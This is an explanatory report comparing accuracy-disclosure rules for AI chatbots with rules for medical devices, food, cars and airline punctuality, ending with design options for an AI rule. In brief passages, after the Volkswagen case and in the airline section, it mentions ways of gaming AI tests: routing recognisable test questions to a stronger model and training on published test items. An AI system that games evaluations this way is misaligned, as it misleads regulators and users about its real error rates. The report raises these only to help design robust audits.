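Italy's competition authority has secured error warnings from chatbot companies without relying on the AI Act. It investigated DeepSeek, Mistral and the maker of NOVA AI for possible unfair commercial practices. On 30 April 2026, it announced that it had closed all three cases by accepting binding commitments, without making a finding of infringement (Italian Competition Authority, 2026).

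Italy's competition authority complained that DeepSeek gave users too little information about "hallucinations". Before the case, DeepSeek displayed only a generic notice, not translated into Italian, that its answers came from AI and were "for reference only", according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. DeepSeek replied that no developer knows how to eliminate hallucinations and that it was already working to reduce them.

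The decision of 16 December 2025 gave DeepSeek 90 days to carry out its commitments. DeepSeek promised a permanent Italian banner below the input box telling users to "always verify the accuracy of the responses", another on the registration page, and an Italian translation of its terms. It also promised an extra banner in conversations about legal, medical or financial matters. This extra banner is a small improvement on most general warnings because it gives users some idea of which answers to check.

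All three companies agreed to put permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows, and to explain before users buy or register that answers may be unreliable. The maker of NOVA AI also agreed to make clear that its service only gives access to other companies' chatbots and doesn't combine or process their answers. This helps users know which companies' error rates are relevant.

DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, while recognizing that current technology can't prevent them entirely. The Italian Competition Authority's announcement describes warnings but mentions no published error rates or target for the improvement. GALA lists the promised methods, including better-filtered training data and access to outside sources, but also gives no target. Without error rates from before and after the investment, the public can't tell whether it worked.

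The commitments bind only these companies. However, Italy's rules on unfair commercial practices implement an EU directive, so authorities in other member states could bring similar cases. A developer with customers in Italy would be wise to show a permanent warning in Italian, even if Article 50 requires only a notice that the product is AI.

### State laws in the United States

US states have passed many AI disclosure laws, mostly about where content came from, what data trained a model, or catastrophic risk. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) reviewed several of them in June 2026. As described there, none requires a company to tell consumers its product's error rate.

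New York came close to requiring a general warning, until Governor Hochul vetoed the bill in November 2026.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, H.B. 452, requires suppliers to disclose at several points that the chatbot is AI. This matters to users who might mistake it for a therapist, but a supplier could comply without revealing how often its chatbot fails to recognize a suicidal user. A product that diagnoses illness may also have to meet medical device rules. Connecticut's S.B. 5, enacted in 2026, includes rules on consumer disclosures, notices of employment decisions and labels for synthetic content.

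Other laws require developers to publish documentation. California's A.B. 2013 makes developers of generative AI describe their training data online, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The AI company xAI challenged the law. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued, and xAI is appealing.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must publish a safety framework and, by the time of each deployment, a transparency report, which can be a system card. They must also report critical safety incidents to regulators within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's S.B. 53. These rules are aimed at disasters, so they don't require developers to report errors such as a wrong meeting time in a summary.

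From 1 February 2027, Washington's H.B. 1170 will require generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users in the state to embed data in images, audio and video about their origin. California's S.B. 942 also has provenance requirements. Like the EU's machine-readable marks, this information can help show that AI made something, but not whether it is accurate.

A company can be liable for a misleading accuracy claim even if no law required it to make the claim. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy in 2026.

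### Whether figures should be mandatory

Recital 74 offers an argument for mandatory figures by comparing AI accuracy with legal metrology, the law of measuring instruments. EU law regulates scales and meters so that buyers can trust the quantities they pay for. The judge in the xAI case reasoned similarly that consumers could use information about training data to assess a model's quality and reliability. That reasoning applies more strongly to publishing error rates than to publishing training data summaries, because error rates measure reliability directly.

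Companies also have reasons not to publish figures voluntarily. Pao and colleagues advise them to use plain, nontechnical language in public, because courts can test a precise claim against a recognized definition but often treat general statements about safety as harmless sales talk. A developer that admits half its stress flags are wrong will also look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. A legal duty to disclose would remove that disadvantage by applying to both.

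The main argument against requiring companies to disclose error rates is that no agreed set of questions exists for testing chatbots, whereas inspectors can test a shop's scale with a certified weight. A single test of Google's AI Overviews by Oumi could support a failure rate of 9% or 61%, depending on how failure is defined. If a law demanded only "the error rate", companies would choose the definition that suited them. The European Parliament and Council also say that applying the high-risk rules before standards were ready could have raised costs significantly.

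Free speech is another obstacle in the United States, and Hochul raised it as an objection even to a warning. The xAI ruling offers some support for mandatory disclosure, but it is preliminary and concerns training data.

The lack of a common test is a good reason not to require a comparable accuracy figure from every product. It is a weaker objection to a duty like Article 13's, which has each provider choose a metric and state the conditions behind it. The objection is weakest for narrow features such as message summaries, which graders can check against the original text, but the AI Act requires no accuracy figures for those features.

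| Duty | Covered product | Required content | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare measured accuracy (AI Act, Articles 13 and 15) | High-risk uses in Annex III, probably including the stress flag | Accuracy level, metrics and foreseeable influences on them, in the instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
| Declare measured accuracy (AI Act, Articles 13 and 15) | High-risk AI in products under Annex I | The same, unless equivalent product rules apply | 2 August 2028 |
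| Say that AI is in use (AI Act, Article 50) | Chatbots and other interactive AI | That the user is dealing with AI, unless obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Say that emotion recognition is in use (AI Act, Article 50) | Emotion recognition, including wearables that infer mood | That the system is operating | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Warn of errors (Italian commitments) | DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI | Permanent warning in Italian, and information before purchase or registration | Announced 30 April 2026 |
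| Say that AI is in use (Utah H.B. 452) | Mental health chatbots | That the chatbot is not human | Enacted 2025 |
| Publish documentation (California A.B. 2013) | Generative AI | Description of training data | Since 1 January 2026; appeal pending |
| Publish documentation (New York RAISE Act) | The most advanced models | Safety framework and transparency report | 1 January 2027 |

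## What medical product labels disclose

Medical regulators make it harder for companies to choose a flattering test by tying a performance figure to an intended use, a tested population and a reference method. A person with diabetes would learn little from a home glucose meter labeled "95% accurate", but much more from a label stating that 95% of readings untrained people took from their own fingertips were within 15% of a laboratory result.

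### The FDA's draft label for AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes this approach to medical devices that contain AI. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers what companies should submit before selling such a device, including its labeling. In US law, labeling includes the manual and other written material that comes with a device, as well as the text on the box.

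The FDA recommends that the label state that the device uses AI and explain what data goes in, what the output means and how much of the work the device automates. The company should describe the data it used to develop the model and, separately, the data it used for testing, including the study sites, the sample size and how experts decided the right answer. Every performance estimate should have a confidence interval. The company should also report results by equipment and by patient characteristics such as age, sex and disease severity. If users can adjust the alert threshold, the label should give the performance at each setting.

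Limitations belong on the label even if they are too minor for a formal warning. The FDA's example is training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. Users who know this can be more cautious when the model suggests that form. Patients and caregivers who use a device should get their own material at a suitable reading level. A company that provides none should explain how these users will understand the output.

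The FDA also offers an example of a model card, based on research into what non-technical readers find useful. It doesn't require a card and warns against treating the example as a template. A completed card for a fictional product, which screens for "Disease X", shows how the fields work:

| Part of the card | Suggested contents | Fictional example |
|---|---|---|
| Device information | Name, version, date and model architecture | Version 1.0.1, December 2023, a convolutional neural network |
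| Regulatory status | Authorization status and file number | Omitted, because the card is already part of the public FDA summary |
| Description | Intended users and use, target patients, instructions, benefits, inputs and outputs, degree of automation | Helps health professionals screen patients over 22 using a 10-second heart recording; not for diagnosis on its own |
| Performance and limitations | Accuracy with 95% intervals, reproducibility, known biases and failures, gaps in the data, supporting evidence | Sensitivity 84%, specificity 83%, from 25,000 patients in five health systems; nobody with a pacemaker |
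| Risk management | Risks, monitoring, updates and communication with users | Wrong follow-up after a false result; automatic performance check every six months |
| Development | Source, type, size and representativeness of the training data | 30,000 patients from two hospital networks |

The reference method is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, taken within 30 days of the recording. A patient has disease X if the scan shows a heart wall at least 15 millimeters thick. Without that definition, a sensitivity of 84% might only mean that the software's results usually matched a doctor's impression.

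The fictional company also set its targets before the study. The lower end of the 95% interval had to be at least 75% for sensitivity and at least 50% for positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. Because small samples have wide intervals, a company can't easily pass such a test by luck. Sensitivity was 87% on the development data but 84% in the separate study, and the card rightly lists the lower figure under performance.

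The FDA then restates the result in plain language. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease and the software finds 168 of them, but it also wrongly flags 136 of the 800 healthy ones. This is much clearer than the "number needed to predict" of 1.97 that follows it.

The card has one serious gap. It gives a positive predictive value of 55%, meaning that 55% of positive results are right, but the share of patients who had the disease, 20%, appears only in the description of the training data. If 2% of the people screened had the disease, only 9% of positive results would be right. Cards should list the base rate next to the positive predictive value.

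This guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put it on the lower-priority "B-list" in an earlier agenda, but Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it was now one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

### Glucose meters in the hands of their users

People with diabetes use home glucose meters to decide whether to eat or how much insulin to take, so a wrong reading can cause harm within hours. The FDA's guidance on over-the-counter meters, last revised in 2020, recommends that 95% of readings fall within 15% of a laboratory result and 99% within 20%, across the meter's whole range. If someone's true level is 100 milligrams per deciliter, the first limit allows readings from 85 to 115. The second limit restricts large errors, because the first alone would let 5% of readings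 be off by any amount.

At least 350 ordinary people should perform the tests, with no training and only the instructions that will come in the box. Each person pricks a finger and takes a reading, and the company compares it with a laboratory measurement of their blood taken at about the same time.

A technician would probably get better results from the same meter than ordinary users, who may have sugar on their fingers, apply too little blood or misread the instructions. These mistakes are part of the error rate that customers experience, so leaving them out would make the meter look better than it is. Bean and colleagues found a much larger gap of this kind between chatbots working alone and people using them.

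The package insert typically presents the results in bands. For an invented meter, they might look like this:

| Difference from the laboratory result | Readings out of 350 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5% | 182 | 52.0% |
| Within 10% | 294 | 84.0% |
| Within 15% | 339 | 96.9% |
| Within 20% | 348 | 99.4% |

Accuracy bands let readers apply their own standard. Someone who needs readings within 10% can see that 84% of this meter's readings are that accurate. The EBU's separate figures for news answers with significant issues and those with issues of any size serve a similar purpose.

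Even a meter that meets the thresholds can mislead its user. Someone with a true level of 65 could get a reading of 74, which is within 15% but above 70, the usual cutoff for low blood sugar. A person who tests four times a day with a meter that just passes will get a reading outside the 15% limit about once every five days. If a meter just passes the study, with 333 of 350 readings inside the limit, the 95% interval is about 92% to 97%, so the true share could be below the threshold.

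Accuracy results obtained before a blood glucose meter goes on sale may not hold for the meters people buy later. In 2018, David Klonoff and colleagues reported in *Diabetes Care* that only six of 18 FDA-cleared meters met the researchers' accuracy standard in all three studies. This result shows why someone other than the manufacturer should keep testing products after launch, though it doesn't show that the present system fails, because the FDA's current thresholds are newer than many of those clearances.

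### Side effects beside a comparison group

A drug's side-effect rate means little unless readers know how often the same thing happens to people who don't take the drug. US rules on prescribing information therefore generally require rates for a comparison group, such as people who took a placebo, unless those rates are unavailable or would mislead.

In the placebo-controlled trials described on the label of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, 8.3% of people taking the drug and 8.2% of people taking a placebo had an inflamed nose and throat, as in a common cold. Without the placebo figure, a reader might blame the drug for 83 cases per 1,000 people instead of about one. Diarrhea affected 6.8% of people on the drug and 6.3% on placebo.

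The invented phone assistant's 15% intent mismatch rate has no such comparison yet, because the developer hasn't measured how often the first line of a message leaves out something the user needs. The stress flag can be compared with chance. Stressful evenings made up 10% of the test, so random flags would have been right about 10% of the time. The assistant's flags were right 47% of the time, which is unimpressive as a diagnosis but far better than guessing.

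Drug labels also separate side effects seen in trials from those that patients and doctors report voluntarily after launch. Labels usually give no rates for the second group, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. AI companies could likewise treat complaints and low ratings as evidence of which errors occur, but not of how often they occur.

Drug labels also carry a standard warning that readers can't directly compare rates from trials of different drugs, because the trial conditions differed. A similar warning beside Oumi's 9% and the EBU's 45% would have prevented a lot of confusion.

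### Predictive tools in health records

Hospitals also buy software that makes predictions about patients, such as alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) covers the health records systems that contain many of these tools. From January 2025, developers of federally certified systems had to let clinical users look up 31 items about each predictive tool they supplied. The items include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, training data, tests of validity and fairness, and update schedule.

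The rule sets no minimum accuracy. Developers have to report how a tool performed on data from the same source as its training data, but they can mark results from outside data as unavailable. This is a weakness because results from outside data are often more useful. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a health records company, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed substantially worse than Epic had reported.

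In December 2025, HHS proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a broader deregulation of health software. The proposal alone doesn't change the rule, so anyone citing it as a precedent should check whether HHS has completed the repeal. Even in full force, the rule requires disclosure to hospital staff, not patients.

### The wellness boundary

Most consumer products are not subject to these requirements. US law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if its only purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to disease. The FDA's guidance *General Wellness*, issued on 6 January 2026, explains when the agency will also refrain from regulating other low-risk wellness products.

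The revision mainly covers wearables that estimate values such as blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, a product that displays values that "mimic those used clinically" can qualify as a general wellness product only if the company has validated those values. The product also must not guide specific clinical action or substitute for an FDA-authorized device.

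The law firm Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026) says that companies may not claim clinical accuracy, clinical equivalence or "medical grade" quality. A product may suggest that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it can't name a disease or call a reading abnormal.

Covington points out that these conditions conflict. A company must validate its clinical-looking values, yet it may struggle to tell customers about the validation without making a forbidden claim. Even stating how far readings differ from those of an arm cuff might look like a claim of clinical accuracy. The FDA has good reason to stop people from treating a fitness band as a medical device, but the policy could also discourage companies from publishing figures that would show the band's limits. The FDA could resolve this by stating that companies may publish validation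 results with a description of the test.

The assistant's stress flag would probably count as a wellness feature, since the FDA treats stress management as a wellness purpose. The flag isn't a clinical value, so the validation condition probably wouldn't apply. The developer could therefore sell the feature in the United States without FDA review or the accuracy figure that the EU's AI Act may require. If the developer advertised the flag as a way to detect an anxiety disorder, the wellness policy would no longer cover the feature.

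### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

The dispute over WHOOP, which makes a screenless fitness band, shows how much a product's status as a medical device depends on its intended use. In 2025, WHOOP introduced Blood Pressure Insights, which, according to MedTech Dive, estimates daily blood pressure from heart rate and blood flow patterns during sleep. WHOOP met with the FDA in mid-May and argued in a letter of 2 June that the feature wasn't a medical device, according to Mintz's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry that Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* (2025).

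The FDA disagreed, and on 14 July 2025 it sent WHOOP a warning letter stating that the company was selling a medical device without clearance or approval. According to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Gets FDA Warning on Blood Pressure Feature Marketing* (2025), the agency reasoned that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. On that view, a company couldn't turn the measurement into a wellness feature by describing it differently. The letter came less than a month after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables and named WHOOP among the devices (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025).

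WHOOP told customers that its blood pressure feature was meant to help them understand how their bodies respond to daily life, not to diagnose or treat any condition. In August it refused to switch the feature off. Bloomberg Government's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) noted that the "MG" in its new band's name, WHOOP MG, stood for "medical grade", which weakened the company's argument.

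The FDA then reversed its position in its January 2026 guidance, which allows wellness products to estimate blood pressure under the new conditions. The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, confirms that the case is closed. The FDA wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified", citing the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labeling. The letter does not cover other WHOOP features or later modifications.

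WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, called the closure "a major development", according to SGB Media's *Whoop gets a win for BPI feature*. But the FDA did not clear the feature as a medical device, and in its letter it didn't explain what WHOOP changed or give an accuracy figure. Customers can learn from the letter that the FDA will tolerate the feature, but not how closely its readings match an arm cuff's.

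### What carries over to general AI assistants

Much of this works for a narrow feature such as message summaries. The developer can recruit ordinary users, set a target before the test and report results beside those of a simple alternative. A general assistant that answers questions about tax, recipes and chest pain is much harder to label.

The FDA faces a similar difficulty with medical devices built on generative AI. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a discussion paper that the agency published in August 2026. The FDA requested comments on the paper, which sets no policy. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported in *GenAI* that the agency had received more than 500 comments.

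In a paper, the FDA acknowledges that tests designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The agency compares the problem to training doctors, who aren't tested on every case they might see. A product would first be tested with something like a board exam and then, depending on its risk, in more realistic settings.

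Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas for the exam. They include whether answers stay reliable across repeated runs and rewordings, whether the product asks useful follow-up questions, and whether it performs equally well for different groups. Refusing too often or showing false confidence would count as a failure. The FDA would test the finished product as people will use it, not the underlying model alone.

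The developer of a general assistant could borrow the idea of testing separate competencies, but a list of scores still wouldn't cover everything people ask. It could publish error rates for the most common uses and name the important uses it hasn't tested. That would be more honest than publishing one overall figure, which would change with the mix of questions.

Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that companies normally derive their pass marks from a product's design requirements, and that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for products with varied outputs. This problem is worse for a chatbot whose maker invites people to ask it anything.

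Frequent updates can also make a published figure outdated within weeks. The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices. Under final guidance from August 2025, a company can submit a plan for future changes and then make the changes it covers without a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For a consumer assistant, the useful part is the commitment to rerun the same tests after each significant change and publish the result with the version number. A developer that rents its model from another company also needs to know when that model changes. The FDA's discussion paper raises this problem but leaves it unresolved.

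The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after launch, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this trade because a study before launch tests only one version on one population. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Consumer assistants generally have no premarket review, so monitoring would be an additional safeguard for them, and it would cost little for companies that already collect usage data.

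Finally, many questions have no single right answer to use as a reference. For medical tasks, the FDA suggests comparing a product with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician", though it leaves open whether the median clinician should be a generalist or a specialist. Both comparisons depend on the profession having an accepted standard of care. No such standard exists for advice on how to word an apology or whether to leave a job. A developer can still count false statements in those answers, or ask users later whether the advice helped, but it shouldn't publish either result as the assistant's accuracy.

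## What car, food and airline disclosures show

American car buyers, shoppers and air passengers read performance figures without a doctor or technician to interpret them. Regulators of cars, food and airlines had to decide who tests a product and how far a published figure may be from the true value, and companies have found weaknesses in the rules they chose.

### Fuel economy: matching the laboratory to the road

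The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases the mileage figures on new cars on laboratory tests, in which a driver runs each model through the same pattern of speeds on rollers. Before the 2008 model year, the figures came from one city test and one highway test, both at mild temperatures with the air conditioning off. The highway test never went above 60 miles an hour. From 1985 the EPA subtracted 10% from city results and 22% from highway results to allow for real conditions, but many drivers still got fewer miles per gallon than the label stated.

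For 2008, the EPA added tests for fast, aggressive driving, for hot weather with the air conditioning on, and for city driving at 20°F. Carmakers could run all five tests or apply formulas that the EPA had fitted to results from cars that had:

city label = 1 / (0.003259 + 1.1805 / city test result)

highway label = 1 / (0.001376 + 1.3466 / highway test result)

A car that scored 30 miles per gallon in the city test and 40 in the highway test would have been labeled 27 city and 31 highway under the old method. The new formulas give 23 and 29.

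The EPA expected city figures to fall by about 12% on average and highway figures by about 8% under the new tests, but some fell much further. The 2007 Toyota Prius's city rating dropped from 60 miles per gallon to 48. The old tests had overstated the mileage of hybrids more than that of other cars, and subtracting the same percentage from every car's figure couldn't correct that. An AI test made up of short, tidy messages would likewise overstate the performance of assistants that struggle with long group chats.

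The label's combined figure assumes 55% city and 45% highway driving for every car. A rule for AI products would need to set a fixed mix of tasks too. The invented phone assistant's error rates ranged from 2.0% for one-to-one messages to 8.0% for group chats. If its developer could choose the mix, it could report 2.7% by assuming 80% one-to-one messages, 15% emails and 5% group chats, or 5.7% by assuming half group chats and a quarter each of the others, without changing the product.

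Carmakers run most of the fuel economy tests themselves, and the EPA repeats about 15% to 20% of them. In November 2012, after complaints from drivers and an EPA audit, Hyundai and Kia lowered the figures for about 900,000 cars from the 2011 to 2013 model years. Most figures fell by one or two miles per gallon, but the highway figure for one version of the Kia Soul fell by six.

The errors came from a preliminary step called a coastdown test. The driver lets the car roll in neutral from highway speed, and the time it takes to slow down shows how much drag the air and tires create. The laboratory then sets its rollers to imitate that drag. If the drag setting is too low, the car will seem more efficient than it is, even if the laboratory runs the main tests carefully. A regulator who reuses the setting will repeat the mistake. Similarly, an auditor who reuses an AI developer's reference answers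 or grader will repeat any errors in them.

Hyundai and Kia blamed procedural errors for overstating their cars' fuel economy. The US government alleged that the companies had picked favorable results instead of averaging many tests, and in 2014 they agreed to pay a $100 million penalty. They had already offered owners debit cards covering the extra fuel cost plus 15%.

A company can also make a product behave differently during a test. In 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. An AI developer could similarly send recognizable test questions to a stronger model than the one its customers get.

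Unlike the EPA's fuel economy test, an AI test has to stay secret and change regularly. The EPA can publish its driving patterns because a car that uses less fuel on them will usually use less on other trips too, but a language model trained on published test questions may do no better on anything else.

### Nutrition labels: how wrong a figure may be

Food makers work out their own label values, from laboratory tests or from databases of ingredients, and the FDA doesn't approve the labels before sale. It can test the food afterwards. Under federal rule 21 CFR 101.9, its sample is normally 12 packages chosen at random from one production lot, which a laboratory blends and analyzes together. The permitted difference depends on the nutrient:

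| Nutrient | Rule | Example label | Measured amount that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories, sugars, fat, sodium | No more than 20% above the label | 200 mg of sodium | 240 mg or less |
| Naturally occurring vitamins, minerals, protein and fiber | At least 80% of the label | 5 g of fiber | 4 g or more |
| Vitamins and minerals added to fortified food | At least 100% of the label | 60 mg of vitamin C | 60 mg or more |

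If a soup's label declares 200 mg of sodium and a laboratory finds 230 mg, or 115% of the declared value, the soup passes. If the laboratory finds 250 mg, or 125%, the FDA can treat the soup as misbranded, after allowing for the known imprecision of the laboratory method. The limits mostly apply in one direction, so a maker that overstates the sodium is unlikely to be penalized. An AI rule could similarly penalize only developers whose features make more errors than the developers declared.

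Blending hides differences between packages. If one package contains 300 mg of sodium and the other 11 contain 200 mg, the blend averages 208 mg and passes easily. An average error rate can hide a badly served group of users in the same way.

The choice of serving size can make a figure meaningless. Food makers may declare less than half a gram of fat per serving as zero, and the FDA's reference serving for cooking spray is a quarter of a gram, so they can label a can of almost pure oil as having no fat. An AI developer could similarly mislead users by publishing the error rate per summary instead of the much higher chance of at least one error in a day.

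Enforcement has been weak. In 2008, congressional auditors reported that the FDA had little assurance that companies were complying with labeling rules.

A 20% tolerance also works much better for sodium than for error rates. A laboratory can measure the sodium in a blended soup quite precisely, but an auditor can only estimate an error rate from a sample. Suppose the assistant's true error rate is the 4% its developer declares, and the rule allows up to 4.8%. An auditor who checks 1,000 summaries would still find more than 48 errors about 9% of the time, and would wrongly fail the developer. With only 100 summaries, that chance rises to 37%.

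### Airline punctuality: a failure rate for the flight on sale

Air passengers can see a failure rate for the flight they are considering. The federal rule *Airline Service Quality Performance Reports* (eCFR) requires large US airlines to show on their websites, for each domestic flight, the percentage of arrivals within 15 minutes of schedule and the percentage more than 30 minutes late. They must highlight a flight that was more than 30 minutes late over half the time, and give the cancellation rate if it reached 5%. Airlines can meet these requirements with a prominent link beside the flight.

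The figures cover only the latest month reported, which makes them specific but imprecise. A daily flight that was on time on 24 days out of 30 has a rate of 80%, with a Wilson interval of 63% to 90%. The figures are also slightly old, because airlines load each month's results on the fourth Saturday of the next month. Someone booking on 5 December 2026 would see October's results.

The US Department of Transportation fined Frontier Airlines $40,000 for failing to display the figures, according to an announcement carried by Quality Digest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, selling a chronically delayed flight for more than four months in a row is an unfair or deceptive practice. The rule, reproduced by LegalFix, defines a chronically delayed flight as one that operates at least ten times a month and is canceled or more than 30 minutes late over half the time.

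The department adopted that rule in 2009 but took its first enforcement action only in January 2025, against JetBlue. According to Daily Passport, JetBlue had operated four chronically delayed flights 145 times between June 2022 and November 2023. The penalty was $2 million, half of it to compensate customers.

### How publication changed airlines' behavior

The department has also ranked airlines by punctuality since 1987, counting a flight as late if it arrives at least 15 minutes after schedule. An airline can improve its rank by cutting a delay from 15 minutes to 14, but not by cutting one from 50 minutes to 30. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011), in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, tested whether airlines exploited this. They predicted each flight's delay when it landed, then examined how long the plane took to reach the gate.

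In 1995, Continental began paying every full-time employee $65 in any month that it ranked among the top five airlines. Over the next three years, its planes that were on course to be 15 to 16 minutes late when they landed reached the gate about 13% faster than those expected to be less than 10 minutes late, and also faster than those with much longer delays. TWA showed a similar pattern after starting a bonus program in 1996. Forbes and colleagues found evidence that staff both hurried these planes and misreported some arrival times. In simulations, such selective hurrying could raise an airline's rank by at least one place.

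They found no such pattern at airlines without bonuses, or at three airlines whose bonus targets were almost out of reach. So a published threshold can lead to gaming when employees profit from the result, but it doesn't do so automatically. The American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (2015) warns that the 30-minute figure shown to people booking online could encourage the same behavior. An AI developer that pays staff for a low published error rate should expect them to argue that borderline errors aren't material.

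Airlines can also improve their punctuality without speeding up any flights. Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019) point out in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets* that airlines choose the schedules against which the department measures them. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald article *It's not your imagination. Airlines are padding flight times* (2024) reports a New York Times analysis of flights from New York's Kennedy Airport to Los Angeles. The average trip took 18 minutes longer than in 1995, but airlines had added 23 minutes to the schedule, and the share of flights arriving after their scheduled time fell from 51% to 37%.

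Scheduled durations rose by 8.1% on average across more than 43 million US flights between 1997 and 2017. In *Where did the time go?*, Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem attribute more than 45% of that increase to airlines padding schedules to look more punctual. Their estimate depends on a model of how airlines set schedules, but the model fits the posted times closely.

Padding schedules does help a passenger who has a train to catch, because the published arrival time becomes more realistic. But it also means punctuality rates can rise without flights getting faster. A developer could similarly promise only "the gist" of each message, so that fewer summaries count as wrong. These studies cover schedules and rankings, so they don't show whether seeing a flight's record while booking changes which flight people buy.

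Regulators can also improve a figure by redefining it. As Congress had required, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Cause of Airline Delay and Cancellation Categories* (September 2026) stopped attributing delays to airlines when they result from any of ten kinds of event, including some unscheduled maintenance and the removal of an unruly passenger. Airlines will appear to cause fewer delays, but overall punctuality rates won't change. The department argues that the old category overstated what airlines could control. It also expects passengers to receive fewer amenities and less compensation. If an AI rule let developers exclude errors that they blamed on vague prompts, reported error rates could fall in the same way.

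Unlike airlines, which record the arrival time of every flight, AI developers can check only a sample of their outputs.

### Driver assistance: names and crash counts

A product's name can overstate what the product does. From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars couldn't drive themselves, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The department, which licenses carmakers and dealers, ruled on 16 December 2025 that the terms were misleading. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" or have its dealer license suspended for 30 days.

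Tesla had already adopted the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, the California DMV announced on 17 February in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Four days earlier, Tesla had sued to reverse the false advertising ruling, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision*.

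Customers trying to sue as a group have had less success. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October an appeals court threw out an order allowing Californian customers to bring class action claims. The drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify when buyers can sue together, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

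The California case corrected a name but gave drivers no information about how often the system fails. The nearest federal data come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. Level 2 systems steer and control speed under a driver's constant supervision. Companies must report a crash if one of these systems was in use within the previous 30 seconds and the crash was serious, meaning that someone died or went to the hospital, an air bag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

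Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so the public can't calculate crash rates from their crash reports. Suppose one carmaker reports 200 crashes over a billion miles and another reports 50 over 100 million miles. The first has four times as many crashes but a lower crash rate, at 0.2 per million miles compared with 0.5 for the second.

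Even the crash counts aren't comparable between carmakers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a maker whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns about more of them. A maker without such data may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Publishing the counts alone can therefore make the company with better monitoring look worse. The same would happen to an AI company that made it easy for users to report errors.

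The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research group, asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage figures by location. In its own study of more highly automated vehicles, it discarded 25% of the records because the incidents happened off public roads, involved manual driving or weren't crashes. It then excluded 78% of the rest as less severe than the crashes people usually report to police. That left about one record in six to compare with human driving.

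NHTSA declined to add mileage. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the reports as an early warning of defects, not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency also rejected calls for independent verification, saying this would delay reports and burden companies. Both positions are reasonable for an agency deciding which crashes to investigate, and it can ask for mileage during an investigation, but they don't help a buyer choose a car. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and can reconsider mileage then.

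An AI incident register would miss even more than the crash reports do, because drivers notice crashes but users may not notice a wrong summary.

### Choices for an AI rule

A rule for message summaries could start with a common test. The regulator would define a material error, set the mix of messages, and collect test messages from volunteers, which it would keep secret and replace regularly. This wouldn't work for a general assistant, which has no agreed set of test questions.

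The tolerance should allow for sampling error. If a developer declares an error rate of 4% and the limit is 4.8%, the regulator could fail it only when the whole 95% confidence interval from the audit lies above 4.8%. In an audit of 1,000 summaries, the developer would fail only if the regulator found at least 62 errors. Honest developers would rarely fail, but a feature with a true error rate of 5.5% would pass about four times in five. Larger audits would catch more features that exceed the limit, but they would cost more.

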